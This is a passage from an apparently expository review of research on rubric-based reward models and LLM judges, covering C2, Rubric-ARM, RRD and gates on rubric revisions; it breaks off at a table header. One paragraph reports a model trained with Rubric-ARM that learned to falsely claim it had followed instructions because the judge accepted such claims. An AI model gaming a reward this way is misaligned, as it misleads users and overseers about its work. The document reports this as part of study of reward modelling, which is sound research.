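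- a plain request for criteria;
- a request that specifies valid, discriminating and stable criteria;
- a choice among revised criteria, based on how two judges scored six sample answers of varying quality;
- the same choice, after removing criteria that failed a check of their meaning.

| Method | Discrimination (higher is better) | Disagreement between judges (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
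| Plain request | 0.511 | 0.275 | 48.1% |
| Request for sound criteria | 0.521 | 0.273 | 48.4% |
| Choice by sample answers | 0.545 | 0.251 | 49.0% |
| Meaning check, then sample answers | 0.530 | 0.263 | 49.9% |

Asking for sound criteria changed almost nothing. Testing the criteria on sample answers improved discrimination and stability more, but 17.8% of the criteria chosen this way failed the check of their meaning. A criterion can reliably separate answers and still have little to do with the task. Reading the criteria is therefore somewhat useful as a filter, even if it can't identify the ones that work best.

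The gains in accuracy are too small to support much more than that. The best method beat the plain request by 1.9 points, or about 14 pairs in 750, and no method did better than guessing. Low scores are not surprising, because *RubricBench* favours pairs in which the worse answer looks better. But Zhang and colleagues' judges reached at least 73% on the full benchmark with human rubrics. The measure of discrimination may be part of the problem. It records how far apart a criterion puts the two answers but not which one comes out ahead, so a criterion that reliably favours the worse answer gets a high score. Judges can also agree about such a criterion.

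Qian and colleagues then built a full system, ARTS-Hybrid, which breaks the task into progressively smaller requirements and uses both the meaning check and the sample answers. They compared it with three other ways of generating rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated the rubrics for coverage, concreteness, lack of repetition and ease of use, and a judge used them on six sets of preference pairs. The last column below shows the average change in the judge's accuracy across the six sets, compared with using no rubric.

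| Source of rubrics | Overall rating | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 2.05 | 0.0 points |
| Written after seeing answers | 2.03 | +0.8 |
| Q-World, which expands criteria step by step | 2.00 | +1.7 |
| ARTS-Hybrid | 2.21 | +4.2 |

ARTS-Hybrid ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other three sources reverses from one measure to the other. Q-World's rubrics rated worst on repetition, at 1.04 when every other source scored above 2.3, yet they raised accuracy more than two of those sources did. The overall ratings of the three lower-ranked sources are so close that their order may be due to chance. ARTS-Hybrid's lead doesn't show that models can spot bad rubrics by reading them either, because ARTS-Hybrid had already tested its criteria on sample answers, and its accuracy may come from that testing rather than from anything visible in the rubrics.

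### Similarity to an expert's rubric

Another way to inspect a model-written rubric is to compare it with one an expert wrote for the same prompt. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested how informative this comparison is. They had Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write rubrics for 105 medical questions from HealthBench, working from the question alone.

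All three models did moderately well by the usual measures. When a language model rated how closely their criteria matched the experts', the overlap was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it fell as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

The researchers then measured what happens when an answer changes to suit the model's rubric:

1. GPT-5.6-Terra answers the question, and a judge marks the answer against both rubrics.
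2. GPT-5.6-Terra edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes every criterion in the model's rubric.
3. The judge marks the new answer against the expert's rubric.

The result is the net number of expert criteria gained, divided by the number the answer failed before the edit. If an answer passes six of ten expert criteria before the edit and seven after, its net gain is one out of a possible four, or 25%.

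The gain was 11% with Claude Opus 5's rubrics but not distinguishable from zero with the other two models' rubrics, even though those overlapped moderately with the experts' criteria. An answer could meet every criterion in these two models' rubrics and be no better by the expert's standard.

Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail every criterion in a model's rubric, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed before. An answer that fails a whole rubric may be poor by almost any standard, which could explain some of this. But the same difference appeared when the researchers had answers edited for one criterion at a time. Making an answer pass a criterion it had failed left its results on the expert criteria no better for 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria. Making an answer fail a criterion it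 had passed left those results no worse for only 47% to 57%.

The model-written rubrics therefore seem to share the experts' basic requirements, which a good answer already meets, and to miss the more demanding ones. Textual similarity partly reflects this difference, but averaging over the whole rubric hides it. On a scale from 0 to 9, the criteria that answers already passed scored about 4.5 for similarity to the experts' criteria, compared with about 3.5 for those they failed.

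This could matter a lot for preference pairs. If two strong answers both meet the basic requirements, only the demanding requirements can separate them, and the models' rubrics were weakest on those. Skalnes and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured changes in expert scores, not a judge's accuracy. Among the models whose answers they edited, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 also didn't fit the pattern.

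Experts' rubrics are not a perfect standard either. In the same study, a physician's answer scored higher than a deliberately poor one under the experts' rubrics only about 60% of the time. Some developers avoid comparing their rubrics with experts' rubrics at all. Skalnes and colleagues describe Health-SCORE, which condenses HealthBench's criteria into a shared set of 29. Its developers evaluate the set by using it to train a model and grading that model's answers.

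### How to run the missing test

The rubrics that Aich and colleagues damaged would suit a direct test because each has a clean counterpart. An experimenter would need pairs of answers to the same 60 tasks, with gold labels, and could then run the forecasting test described earlier with the answers hidden. Comparing the judge's accuracy with clean and damaged rubrics would show which of the nine failures mislead it and whether its forecasts had identified them.

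Earlier experiments supply only parts of this. GPT-5 had seen the answers when it rated Kawabata and Sugawara's rubrics. Yue and colleagues warned their judges about the rubrics but didn't record which ones the judges thought were bad. As a next step, Aich and colleagues instead propose training models on clean and damaged rubrics and comparing what they learn. That would measure the harm each failure does in training, but not whether a judge could have predicted that harm.

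## Training a reward model to accept or reject rubrics

A warning in the prompt did not stop bad rubrics from misleading the judges that Yue and colleagues tested. Kawabata and Sugawara instead trained two copies of one base model, in a system called C2 (short for "Cooperative yet Critical"). One copy learns to write helpful rubrics, and the other learns to label each rubric helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. The idea comes from theories of human communication, in which speakers learn what helps their listeners and listeners learn whom to trust. C2 needs only preference pairs for training, not rubrics from people or a stronger model.

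### Labelling rubrics by their effect

The judge has to practise on rubrics with known labels. The base model supplies these before any training, both by writing the rubrics and by judging with them. For each preference pair, Kawabata and Sugawara first measure how strongly the base model favours the gold answer without a rubric:

m₀ = log p(gold | case) − log p(other | case)

This rubric-free margin is positive when the model favours the right answer and negative when it favours the wrong one. The model then writes 16 rubrics for the case, and they measure the margin again with each rubric, m(r). Two rules decide the labels:

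- A rubric is helpful if m(r) is greater than both 0 and m₀.
- A rubric is misleading if m(r) is less than both 0 and m₀.

In the earlier train example, A is the right answer and the judge gives it a probability of 0.60 without a rubric, so the margin is log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Rubric | Probability of A | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 | – |
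| Counts back from check-in | 0.95 | 2.94 | Helpful |
| Vague | 0.61 | 0.45 | Helpful |
| Asks for a friendly tone | 0.55 | 0.20 | None |
| Asks for packing tips | 0.45 | −0.20 | Misleading |
| Rewards length | 0.20 | −1.39 | Misleading |

The rubric about tone does some harm, but it gets no label because the model still favours A. Only the strongest rubric of each kind goes into training, so in this example the judge would train on the rubric about counting back from check-in and the one that rewards length.

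The labelling rules require more than the right sign of Δ. If the model initially favours the wrong answer with a margin of −1.00, a rubric that raises the margin to −0.20 has positive utility but isn't labelled helpful, because the verdict is still wrong.

Kawabata and Sugawara started with 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection with AI-generated preference labels. For each pair, the base model wrote 16 rubrics, looking for at least one that led it to the right answer and one that led it to the wrong answer. If either kind was missing, it tried up to five more times, and they discarded the pair if it still failed. They kept 4,903 pairs (98%) for Tulu3-8B and 4,648 (93%) for Qwen3-8B. An untrained judge is evidently easy to sway, though it sometimes needed as many as 96 attempts to produce both kinds of rubric.

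### Training the writer and the judge

The rubric writer learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each case, the helpful rubric is the better output and the misleading rubric is the worse one.

The judge learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at the same input and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The judge makes eight attempts at each input. An attempt earns +1 or −1 for its format, for its verdict and, when there is a rubric, for its label:

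reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.3 × label + 0.1 × format

An output in a valid format earns 1.0 if both the verdict and the label are correct, 0.4 if only the verdict is correct, and −0.2 if only the label is correct. Kawabata and Sugawara chose these weights by trying several combinations on 500 other examples.

Nearly every case appears in training three times: without a rubric, with the helpful one and with the misleading one. Because these cases come with both kinds of rubric, the judge can't predict the label from the case alone. But the training includes no neutral rubrics, although most rubrics in the earlier experiment barely affected the judge and so fit neither of C2's two labels.

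When C2 judges a new case, the writer produces one rubric, and the judge reads it with the prompt and both answers. The judge reasons, labels the rubric "helpful" or "misleading", and then gives a verdict. C2 keeps the verdict if the label is "helpful". Otherwise, it discards the verdict and asks the same judge to decide again without the rubric. C2 also instructs the judge to replace a faulty rubric with its own criteria, but at this stage those criteria don't affect the final verdict.

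### Accuracy on preference pairs

Kawabata and Sugawara compare C2 mainly with an ordinary judge, which they trained by GRPO on the same 5,000 pairs without rubrics. The two judges had similar amounts of training because the ordinary one went through its smaller dataset three times. On JudgeBench, a case counts as correct only if the judge chooses correctly whichever answer comes first.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
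|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, untrained | 67.2% | 56.1% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary | 73.7% | 64.9% | 45.6% | 35.8% | 55.0% |
| Tulu3-8B, C2 | 77.2% | 65.6% | 50.7% | 39.8% | 58.3% |
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary, Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 84.9% | 77.7% | 59.6% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 89.1% | 80.1% | 69.7% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 89.8% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
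| Qwen3-8B, C2 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary, Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 91.3% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 78.4% |

C2 beats the ordinary judge by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and 3.8 with Qwen3. The averages vary by only about 0.4 between training runs, so both gains are probably real. But the ordinary Qwen3 judge is a weak baseline because training did not make it more accurate.

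According to the paper's abstract, C2 lets an 8B judge match the accuracy it would have with rubrics from a model four times as large. This is true of Qwen3 but not of Tulu3, which gained 15.4 points from Qwen3-32B's rubrics and only 3.3 from C2. Some of the larger gain may have come from Qwen3-32B's own judgment of the answers, as noted earlier. Even so, training a weak model on its own best and worst rubrics raised accuracy much less than using a stronger model's rubrics.

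C2 also uses more computation than the ordinary judge. On RewardBench it generates 2.3 to 2.4 times as many tokens, and a Qwen3 judgment takes 4.8 seconds instead of 2.0. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Kawabata and Sugawara gave the ordinary judge 2.5 times as many votes as C2 on each case. C2 still led by two to three points with Tulu3 and by about two with Qwen3, whether C2 had 4 votes or 32, so extra votes don't explain its lead, at least on that benchmark.

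Models trained on C2's verdicts also improved more than those trained on the ordinary judge's. For each of 20,000 prompts, the judge picked preferred and rejected answers from eight drafts, and the base model was then trained on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length, Tulu3's win rate rose from 12.8% to 19.0% with the ordinary judge and to 25.0% with C2. Qwen3's rose from 37.4% to 38.2% and 40.9%, respectively. GPT-4o decided these comparisons, so the gains could partly reflect preferences it shares with the judges used in training.

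In another experiment, C2 and the ordinary judge each picked the best of 16 drafts by Qwen3-8B for each question. C2's picks were right on 92.6% of MATH500 problems, against 90.2% for the ordinary judge's, and on 47.5% of GPQA-Diamond science questions, against 44.4%. C2 used more computation per judgment in this experiment, but shared preferences can't explain the gains because the questions had definite answers.

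### When most of the rubrics are bad

None of these results shows that C2 rejects the right rubrics. The most direct evidence on that comes from a test in which Kawabata and Sugawara varied the share of bad rubrics. They reused their 300 cases, each with one rubric GPT-5 rated highly and one it rated poorly, and gave the judges five mixes, from 90% high-rated rubrics to 10%. The table shows the two extremes, with the ordinary judges' rubric-free accuracy from the earlier experiment for comparison.

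| Judge | No rubric | 90% high-rated | 10% high-rated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 61.0% | 73% | 52% | −21 |
| Qwen3-8B, C2 | not reported | 76% | 70% | −6 |
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary | 50.3% | 53% | 39% | −14 |
| Tulu3-8B, C2 | not reported | 51% | 46% | −5 |

Bad rubrics reduce C2's accuracy much less than the ordinary judge's. When only 10% of the rubrics are rated highly, C2's Qwen3 judge is 18 points more accurate than the ordinary one using the same rubrics. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, while C2's training labels came from a different procedure, so C2's resistance to bad rubrics isn't limited to the kind of label it was trained on.

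But C2's Qwen3 judge is more accurate than we would expect from rubric selection alone. When 10% of the rubrics are high-rated, it is nine points more accurate than the ordinary judge with no rubric. If the ordinary judge accepted every high-rated rubric and rejected every low-rated one, it would reach only 62.4% on this mix. C2's judge may be better at comparing answers after its training, with or without a rubric, or it may have found low-rated rubrics that happened to help. Measuring its accuracy on these cases without a rubric would help to separate the two explanations.

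A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a judge selects rubrics well, either. A judge that ignored every rubric would show no drop, while one that accepted all the good rubrics and no bad ones would lose accuracy as the good ones became scarce. To illustrate, suppose there are two judges for which, as for the ordinary Qwen3 judge, following a high-rated rubric adds 13.7 points on average and following a low-rated one subtracts 11.7.

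| Invented judge | High-rated rubrics accepted | Low-rated rubrics accepted | Accuracy with no rubric | At 90% high-rated | At 10% high-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 55% | 0% | 69.2% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 72.7% | 76% | 70% |

Two different judges could match C2's results at the two extremes. The first never follows a low-rated rubric. The second accepts rubrics at random but is better at judging without them. Testing both without any rubrics would tell them apart. Compared with their scores when only 10% of rubrics are high-rated, the first would score 0.8 points lower and the second 2.7 points higher.

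Kawabata and Sugawara also plot results for C2 with the fallback switched off, so the judge's first verdict stands even when the judge labels the rubric misleading. The benefit of the fallback grows as low-rated rubrics become more common. Random rejection would produce the same pattern, because discarding rubrics improves accuracy when most of them are bad. A clear benefit when 90% of rubrics are high-rated would be stronger evidence that the judge can tell which rubrics mislead it, since random rejection would lower accuracy there.

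The Tulu3 results are less encouraging. When 90% of the rubrics are high-rated, C2 scores two points below the ordinary judge, which Kawabata and Sugawara attribute to a weaker model rejecting useful rubrics. That is plausible, but two points is about six cases in 300 and could be chance. Any imperfect selector can also lose to a judge that follows every rubric when nearly all of them are good. When only 10% are high-rated, C2 scores 46%, well above the ordinary judge's 39%. But the ordinary judge scores 50.3% with no rubric, so a developer who expected rubrics this poor would have done better to use the ordinary judge without them.

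### How accurate are the labels?

Kawabata and Sugawara do not report how often C2's judge labels rubrics correctly, how often it rejects one, or how accurate it is when given no rubric. They could have used the procedure that labelled the training rubrics to label a separate test set, then measured how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a rubric.

Instead of these rates, the appendix gives four examples, two labeled as successes and two as failures. One failure is the false rejection in the home-heating case. In the other, about a pile of stones, the rubric was sound and the judge mixed up the two answers, though the appendix presents it as a case of trusting a misleading rubric. So none of the four is a real example of false acceptance.

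The successes are ambiguous too. In one, the judge rejects a rubric that wrongly treats commas as parts of words, but only after using that criterion to fault answer B for removing commas. That favours answer A, which is correct. The rubric may therefore have helped the judge reach the right verdict, in which case it was flawed but didn't mislead.

In the other success, about bubble solution, the judge picks answer B before it assesses the rubric. It then calls the rubric reliable partly because the rubric "correctly identifies" B as the more detailed and accurate answer. The label here records that the rubric favors the answer the judge had already picked. One example can't show how common this is, but a control that predicts each label from the verdict the judge gives without a rubric could.

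### Which parts of C2 matter

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system at a time, give some idea of where the gains come from. Kawabata and Sugawara report theirs on three benchmarks, leaving out JudgeBench. Averaging their main results over the same three makes every pairing of writer and judge comparable.

| Judge and source of rubrics | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, no rubric | 61.4% | 79.6% |
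| Ordinary judge, untrained writer | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary judge, C2's writer | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| C2's judge, untrained writer | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| C2's judge, C2's writer | 64.5% | 83.5% |

Both the judge and the rubric writer contribute to C2's accuracy. With Tulu3, the untrained writer's rubrics lowered the ordinary judge's accuracy by 2.8 points, while C2's judge, using rubrics from the same writer, scored 1.9 points above the ordinary judge without rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that the judge matters more than the writer. Replacing C2's judge lowers accuracy by 1.8 points with Tulu3 and 2.3 with Qwen3, while replacing its writer lowers it by 1.2 and 1.5. The two effects differ by less than a point for each model, and Kawabata and Sugawara don't report how much the ablation results vary between runs.

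The comparison also changes several things at once, because C2's judge, unlike the ordinary judge, was trained with rubrics, was rewarded for labelling them and could fall back on a verdict made without one. A judge trained on the same rubrics without the reward for labels would show whether learning to assess them made a difference.

Accuracy fell most when both the judge and the rubric writer were trained without misleading rubrics. It dropped to 60.9% for Tulu3, slightly below the ordinary judge with no rubric, and to 80.7% for Qwen3. A judge trained only on good rubrics may learn to trust any rubric it receives. But the writer could not learn by DPO without bad examples, so Kawabata and Sugawara trained it to imitate the helpful rubrics instead, and this change may explain part of the loss.

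### A rubric writer that acts as a second judge

C2's writer sees both answers, and its training favours the rubrics that most increase the base model's preference for the gold answer. A rubric that just names the better answer could do this very well. The writer might therefore learn to judge the answers and state its verdict in the rubric. Calling a rubric "helpful" would then mean little more than that two judges agree.

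A rubric can imply the verdict without stating it. In the problem about the greatest common divisor, the rubric from C2's writer contrasts a minimum of 72 with "an incorrect minimal sum (e.g., 120)", and the rejected answer gives 120. A judge can therefore match the numbers without doing any mathematics.

Evidence suggests that the criteria also improved. In the blind reading described earlier, Kawabata and Sugawara also checked 80 rubrics from C2's Qwen3 writer.

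| Fault | Untrained writer | C2's writer |
|---|---|---|
| Only abstract questions | 27 | 4 |
| Irrelevant criteria | 21 | 10 |
| Missing requirements | 17 | 8 |
| Requirements beyond the prompt | 10 | 15 |
| Contradictions | 3 | 3 |
| No fault | 28 | 42 |

C2 describes the increase in excessive requirements as a side effect of training the writer to separate the answers more sharply. GPT-5's mean rating of the rubrics also rose, from 2.11 to 2.66 for Tulu3's and from 3.15 to 3.52 for Qwen3's. In the two mathematical examples from C2's writer, the opening analysis describes an ideal answer without saying which answer is better.

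Better criteria and hidden verdicts could both contribute to C2's accuracy. Removing the opening analysis before the judge reads the rubric and hiding the answers from the writer would help to separate the two effects. A system of two judges that check each other could still be useful, but its success would be weaker evidence that judges can recognise bad criteria.

The training labels may also go out of date as the judge learns, because Kawabata and Sugawara label the rubrics only once. They could update the labels by measuring the rubrics' effects again on the partly trained judge. They also tested only two 8B models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, so we can't tell from their results whether a much larger judge would gain more or less. Tulu3's weaker results fit their view that selection depends on reasoning ability, but the two models differ in other ways too.

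### Rubric-ARM has no option to decline

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also train a rubric writer and a judge to work together. Both parts of their system, Rubric-ARM, start from Qwen3-8B, but its writer sees only the prompt. Training goes as follows:

1. Both models learn to imitate existing examples of rubrics and judgments.
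2. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per preference pair, while GRPO trains the judge to choose the gold answer using that rubric.
3. The judge stays fixed, and GRPO rewards the writer when its rubric leads the judge to the gold answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for three rounds in all.

The judge is trained before the rubric writer because its early training is more stable. With the rubric fixed, the noise in the judge's reward comes only from whether its verdict is right, while the writer's reward also varies from one rubric to the next. Training the writer first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

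Rubric-ARM's judge cannot reject a rubric. Training rewards the judge for a correct verdict and for following a format in which it addresses every criterion, explains each assessment and then justifies a decision. In principle, the judge could learn from the verdict reward to give bad criteria less weight, because that reward depends only on the final choice. But it gets no reward for identifying a bad rubric, and the format still requires it to work through every criterion.

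That requirement does help on some tasks, such as those with exact instructions, where a judge gains from checking each one. Without the format reward, average accuracy fell to 72.6%, and accuracy on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2 fell from 41.9% to 25.6%.

Xu and colleagues reported that the full system scored 74.8%, compared with 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. They didn't test their trained judge without rubrics, but Yue and colleagues did. It scored 62.0% on RewardBench 2 without the writer's rubrics and 60.8% with them. On the older RewardBench, it scored 85.5% without them and 79.4% with them.

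The two papers may give such different impressions because they used different tasks. Xu and colleagues used only the chat sections of RewardBench and the precise instruction following and Focus sections of RewardBench 2. Yue and colleagues included safety, where the full Rubric-ARM system scored 42.7% on RewardBench 2, compared with 69.6% for an untrained Qwen3-8B with no rubric. An option to reject the rubric could be valuable on safety tasks. Replacing rubrics with Yue and colleagues' domain guides raised the Rubric-ARM judge's average on RewardBench 2 to 75.4%.

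### Useful rubrics that experts would not write

Rewarding a rubric writer when its rubrics lead to correct verdicts can also change the criteria it writes. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026), who also worked on Rubric-ARM, trained a 4B model to write rubrics from the prompt alone. They trained it first on a stronger model's rubrics, then with a reward for each rubric that led a fixed judge to score the preferred answer higher.

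The second stage raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% but made the rubrics less like those of experts. F1, which combines the share of expert criteria the writer recovers with the share of its own criteria that match them, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction following. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

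Liu and Wang attribute the change to the reward, which is zero for a tie. Two answers often both meet a yes/no requirement, but they nearly always differ on a graded quality. C2's rubric writer is given the answers and learns by a different method, but it also learns from how rubrics affect verdicts. Its gains in accuracy therefore don't guarantee that its criteria are closer to what the user asked for.

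They also used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO, and the model's average on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. Of its 541 answers, 56 explicitly claimed to comply with the instructions, compared with one before training. Training had apparently rewarded such claims because the judge accepted them. Rejecting bad rubrics wouldn't solve this problem, because a judge can accept a false claim even when the rubric is sound. Xu and colleagues had reported gains on every IFEval measure for GRPO with the same starting model, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

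### Letting the writer abstain

*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a system with a fallback closer to C2's. The system judges whether AI agents have completed tasks on graphical interfaces such as websites and phone apps. Each task gets a coarse rubric for its category, and a second stage can add a finer one for the specific instruction. If that stage abstains, the judge uses the coarse rubric alone.

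This approach decides whether to use a rubric before the judgment, whereas C2's judge decides after reading the answers. This avoids the risk that a judge will reject a rubric merely because it disagrees with the judge's preferred answer. But the judge can't reject a fine rubric that the second stage should have withheld, and it must always use the coarse one.

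## Checking rubrics by results, agreement or uncertainty

C2 trains its judge to accept or reject a rubric when reading the answers. A developer can also decide whether to use a rubric without having the judge evaluate it, based on the verdicts the rubric produces, how consistently several judges apply it, or how uncertain the judge is without it.

### Filters on labelled cases

The simplest way to filter rubrics needs a preference pair with a gold label for each one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to build OpenRubrics, a collection of model-written rubrics for training. They kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the answer labelled as better.

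This filter catches rubrics that lead the judge to the wrong answer on that pair, but it passes any rubric that leaves a correct verdict unchanged. The rubric in the train example that asks for a friendly tone would pass, and so would a rubric whose criteria just describe the winning answer, which a model can easily write if it sees the labelled pair. The filter also can't check a rubric for a new prompt that has no label, so it is mainly useful for preparing training data.

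Shen and colleagues filter single criteria and replace the label with a guess. Their system, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), works as follows:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the prompt, and a model drafts criteria with these eight answers in view.
2. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. RRD discards a criterion that favours an answer by Llama3-8B, a weak model, over one by GPT-4o. It also discards criteria that largely repeat others.
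4. The process stops once RRD has rejected more than 15 proposals.

RRD also reduces the weight of criteria that tend to give the same verdict. The table gives accuracy on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
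| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Sample answers alone account for 11.2 of GPT-4o's 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench. In the other three columns, sample answers alone didn't beat judging without a rubric, but RRD did. RRD adds the splitting, the filters and the new weights all at once, so these results don't show how much the filters contribute.

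The third step assumes that the stronger model wrote the better answer. This step can catch criteria that reward the typical faults of weak models, but a criterion that rewards length or polish will pass if GPT-4o's answers are longer or more polished. The assumption also has little bearing on the JudgeBench test, where GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair.

### Gates on revisions

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that such reviews can ruin a good rubric, and they designed gates that accept or block each proposed change.

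In their main task, an AI agent inspects a company's cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. They prepared 108 reports on 12 invented systems, 36 correct and 72 with a known flaw. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a report passes only if it meets all of them. Under this rule, a few unnecessary criteria can cause many correct reports to fail. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct reports pass.

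Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a hand-written rubric for four rounds without seeing any labels. The original rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports, while the revised versions from two runs passed 5.6% and 11.1%. Most of the new criteria required advice on fixing the weaknesses, which was not part of the task.

Asgari and colleagues decide which criteria to keep using the Shapley value, a way of dividing a result among the members of a group. If a report fails k criteria, each of them gets a share of 1/k. The shares are equal because, if someone added the criteria to the rubric in random order, each of those k would be equally likely to come first and change the verdict from pass to fail. A criterion's share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. A criterion has a unique catch if it is the only one that a flawed report fails.

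The Shapley gate blocks deleting a criterion that has a unique catch, adding a criterion that has any blame, and making a rewrite that fails another correct report or loses a unique catch. The table shows the answers for one system, whose public storage folder exposed payroll files. The hand-written rubric had six criteria, and the reviewed one had nine.

| Report | Hand-written criteria it fails | Reviewed criteria it fails |
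|---|---|---|
| Three correct reports | None | 3, 6, 7 |
| Omits a logging fault | 6 | 3, 6, 7 |
| Invents an exposure (two reports) | 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Blames the wrong storage account | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Overstates the danger | 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| Omits a weakness nobody had planned for | None | 3, 6, 7 |

The gate's decisions follow from these answers:

1. Reviewed criteria 3, 6 and 7 ask for advice on fixing the exposure, for a logging fault on a second account, and for one of two minor gaps. All three correct reports fail them, so each criterion has 3 × 1/3 = 1 report of blame. The gate blocks them.
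2. The other six reviewed criteria fail no correct report, so the gate accepts them.
3. Hand-written criterion 6 has a unique catch, the report that omits the logging fault. None of the six accepted criteria catches that report, so the gate keeps the old criterion as well.

The resulting rubric has seven criteria. It passes all three correct reports and catches five of the six flawed ones, as the hand-written rubric did.

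The gate can fail to protect criteria that catch rare flaws. Another rubric, which Opus had revised using 36 labelled reports, had a criterion asking whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. This criterion caught all the unplanned omissions, but each system had only one report with such an omission. When Asgari and colleagues hid that report's label from the gate, as a fair test requires, the criterion no longer seemed to catch anything the others missed. The gate let Opus delete it, and the rubric then caught only 25% to 50% of the unplanned omissions. Their combined gate therefore also freezes every criterion that a person wrote or that came from labels.

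The next table shows one series of reviews for each rubric, scored by three judges.

| Measure | Version of the rubric | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports passed | Hand-written | 100.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| | After four rounds, no gate | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| | After four rounds, combined gate | 97.2% | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| Unplanned omissions caught | Taught by labels | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
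| | After four rounds, no gate | 16.7% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| | After four rounds, combined gate | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

Without a gate, the rubrics collapsed under all three judges, so using a different judge would not have prevented it. However, all three are Claude models, and judges from other developers might differ more.

In these series, the combined gate did little better than refusing every revision. The clearest improvement came on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had labelled whether answers were faithful to their source documents. In one RAGTruth series, the Shapley gate without the freeze raised the share of faithful answers passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and the share of unfaithful answers caught from 89.3% to 92.9%. With the freeze, neither figure changed.

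The gates also compare a rubric only with its earlier version, and both may be worse than no rubric. On all 160 RAGTruth answers, a judge without a rubric passed 80.6% of faithful answers and caught 88.1% of unfaithful ones. With the label-taught rubric, scored on 112 of those answers, the rates were 71.4% and 89.3%. That rubric may well have been worse overall than no rubric even before anyone revised it.

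A simpler gate accepts or rejects a whole revision based on how many verdicts get worse on a set of labelled cases. This gate accepted a revision by Sonnet that changed no verdicts on four systems but lowered the share of correct reports that passed on the other eight from 95.8% to 70.8%. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that rubric edits can pass benchmark validation and still lower accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%.

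### Testing a criterion on synthetic answers

A developer without labelled cases can have a model write answers that differ in whether they meet a criterion, then compare them. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, build rubrics this way, testing each proposed criterion on two pairs:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the current rubric and the new criterion. It then edits the answer as little as possible so that it breaks only the new criterion.
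2. The model writes the best answer it can that breaks the new criterion but meets the rest. It then edits this answer to meet the new criterion too.
3. A judge confirms that all four answers meet or break the criteria as intended.
4. A comparator, also a language model, picks the better answer in each pair. The criterion joins the rubric only if the answer that meets it wins both times.

The second pair catches unnecessary criteria. Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps from an answer leaves only "29", which looks worse, so the criterion passes the first test. But an answer can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve that answer, so the criterion fails the second test.

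Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise a bad criterion by reading it. A model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. Two comparators then chose between the original and altered rubrics, using either the rubrics' text or answers written to satisfy each rubric. The table shows how often they chose the original.

| Comparator | Compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
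|---|---|---|---|---|
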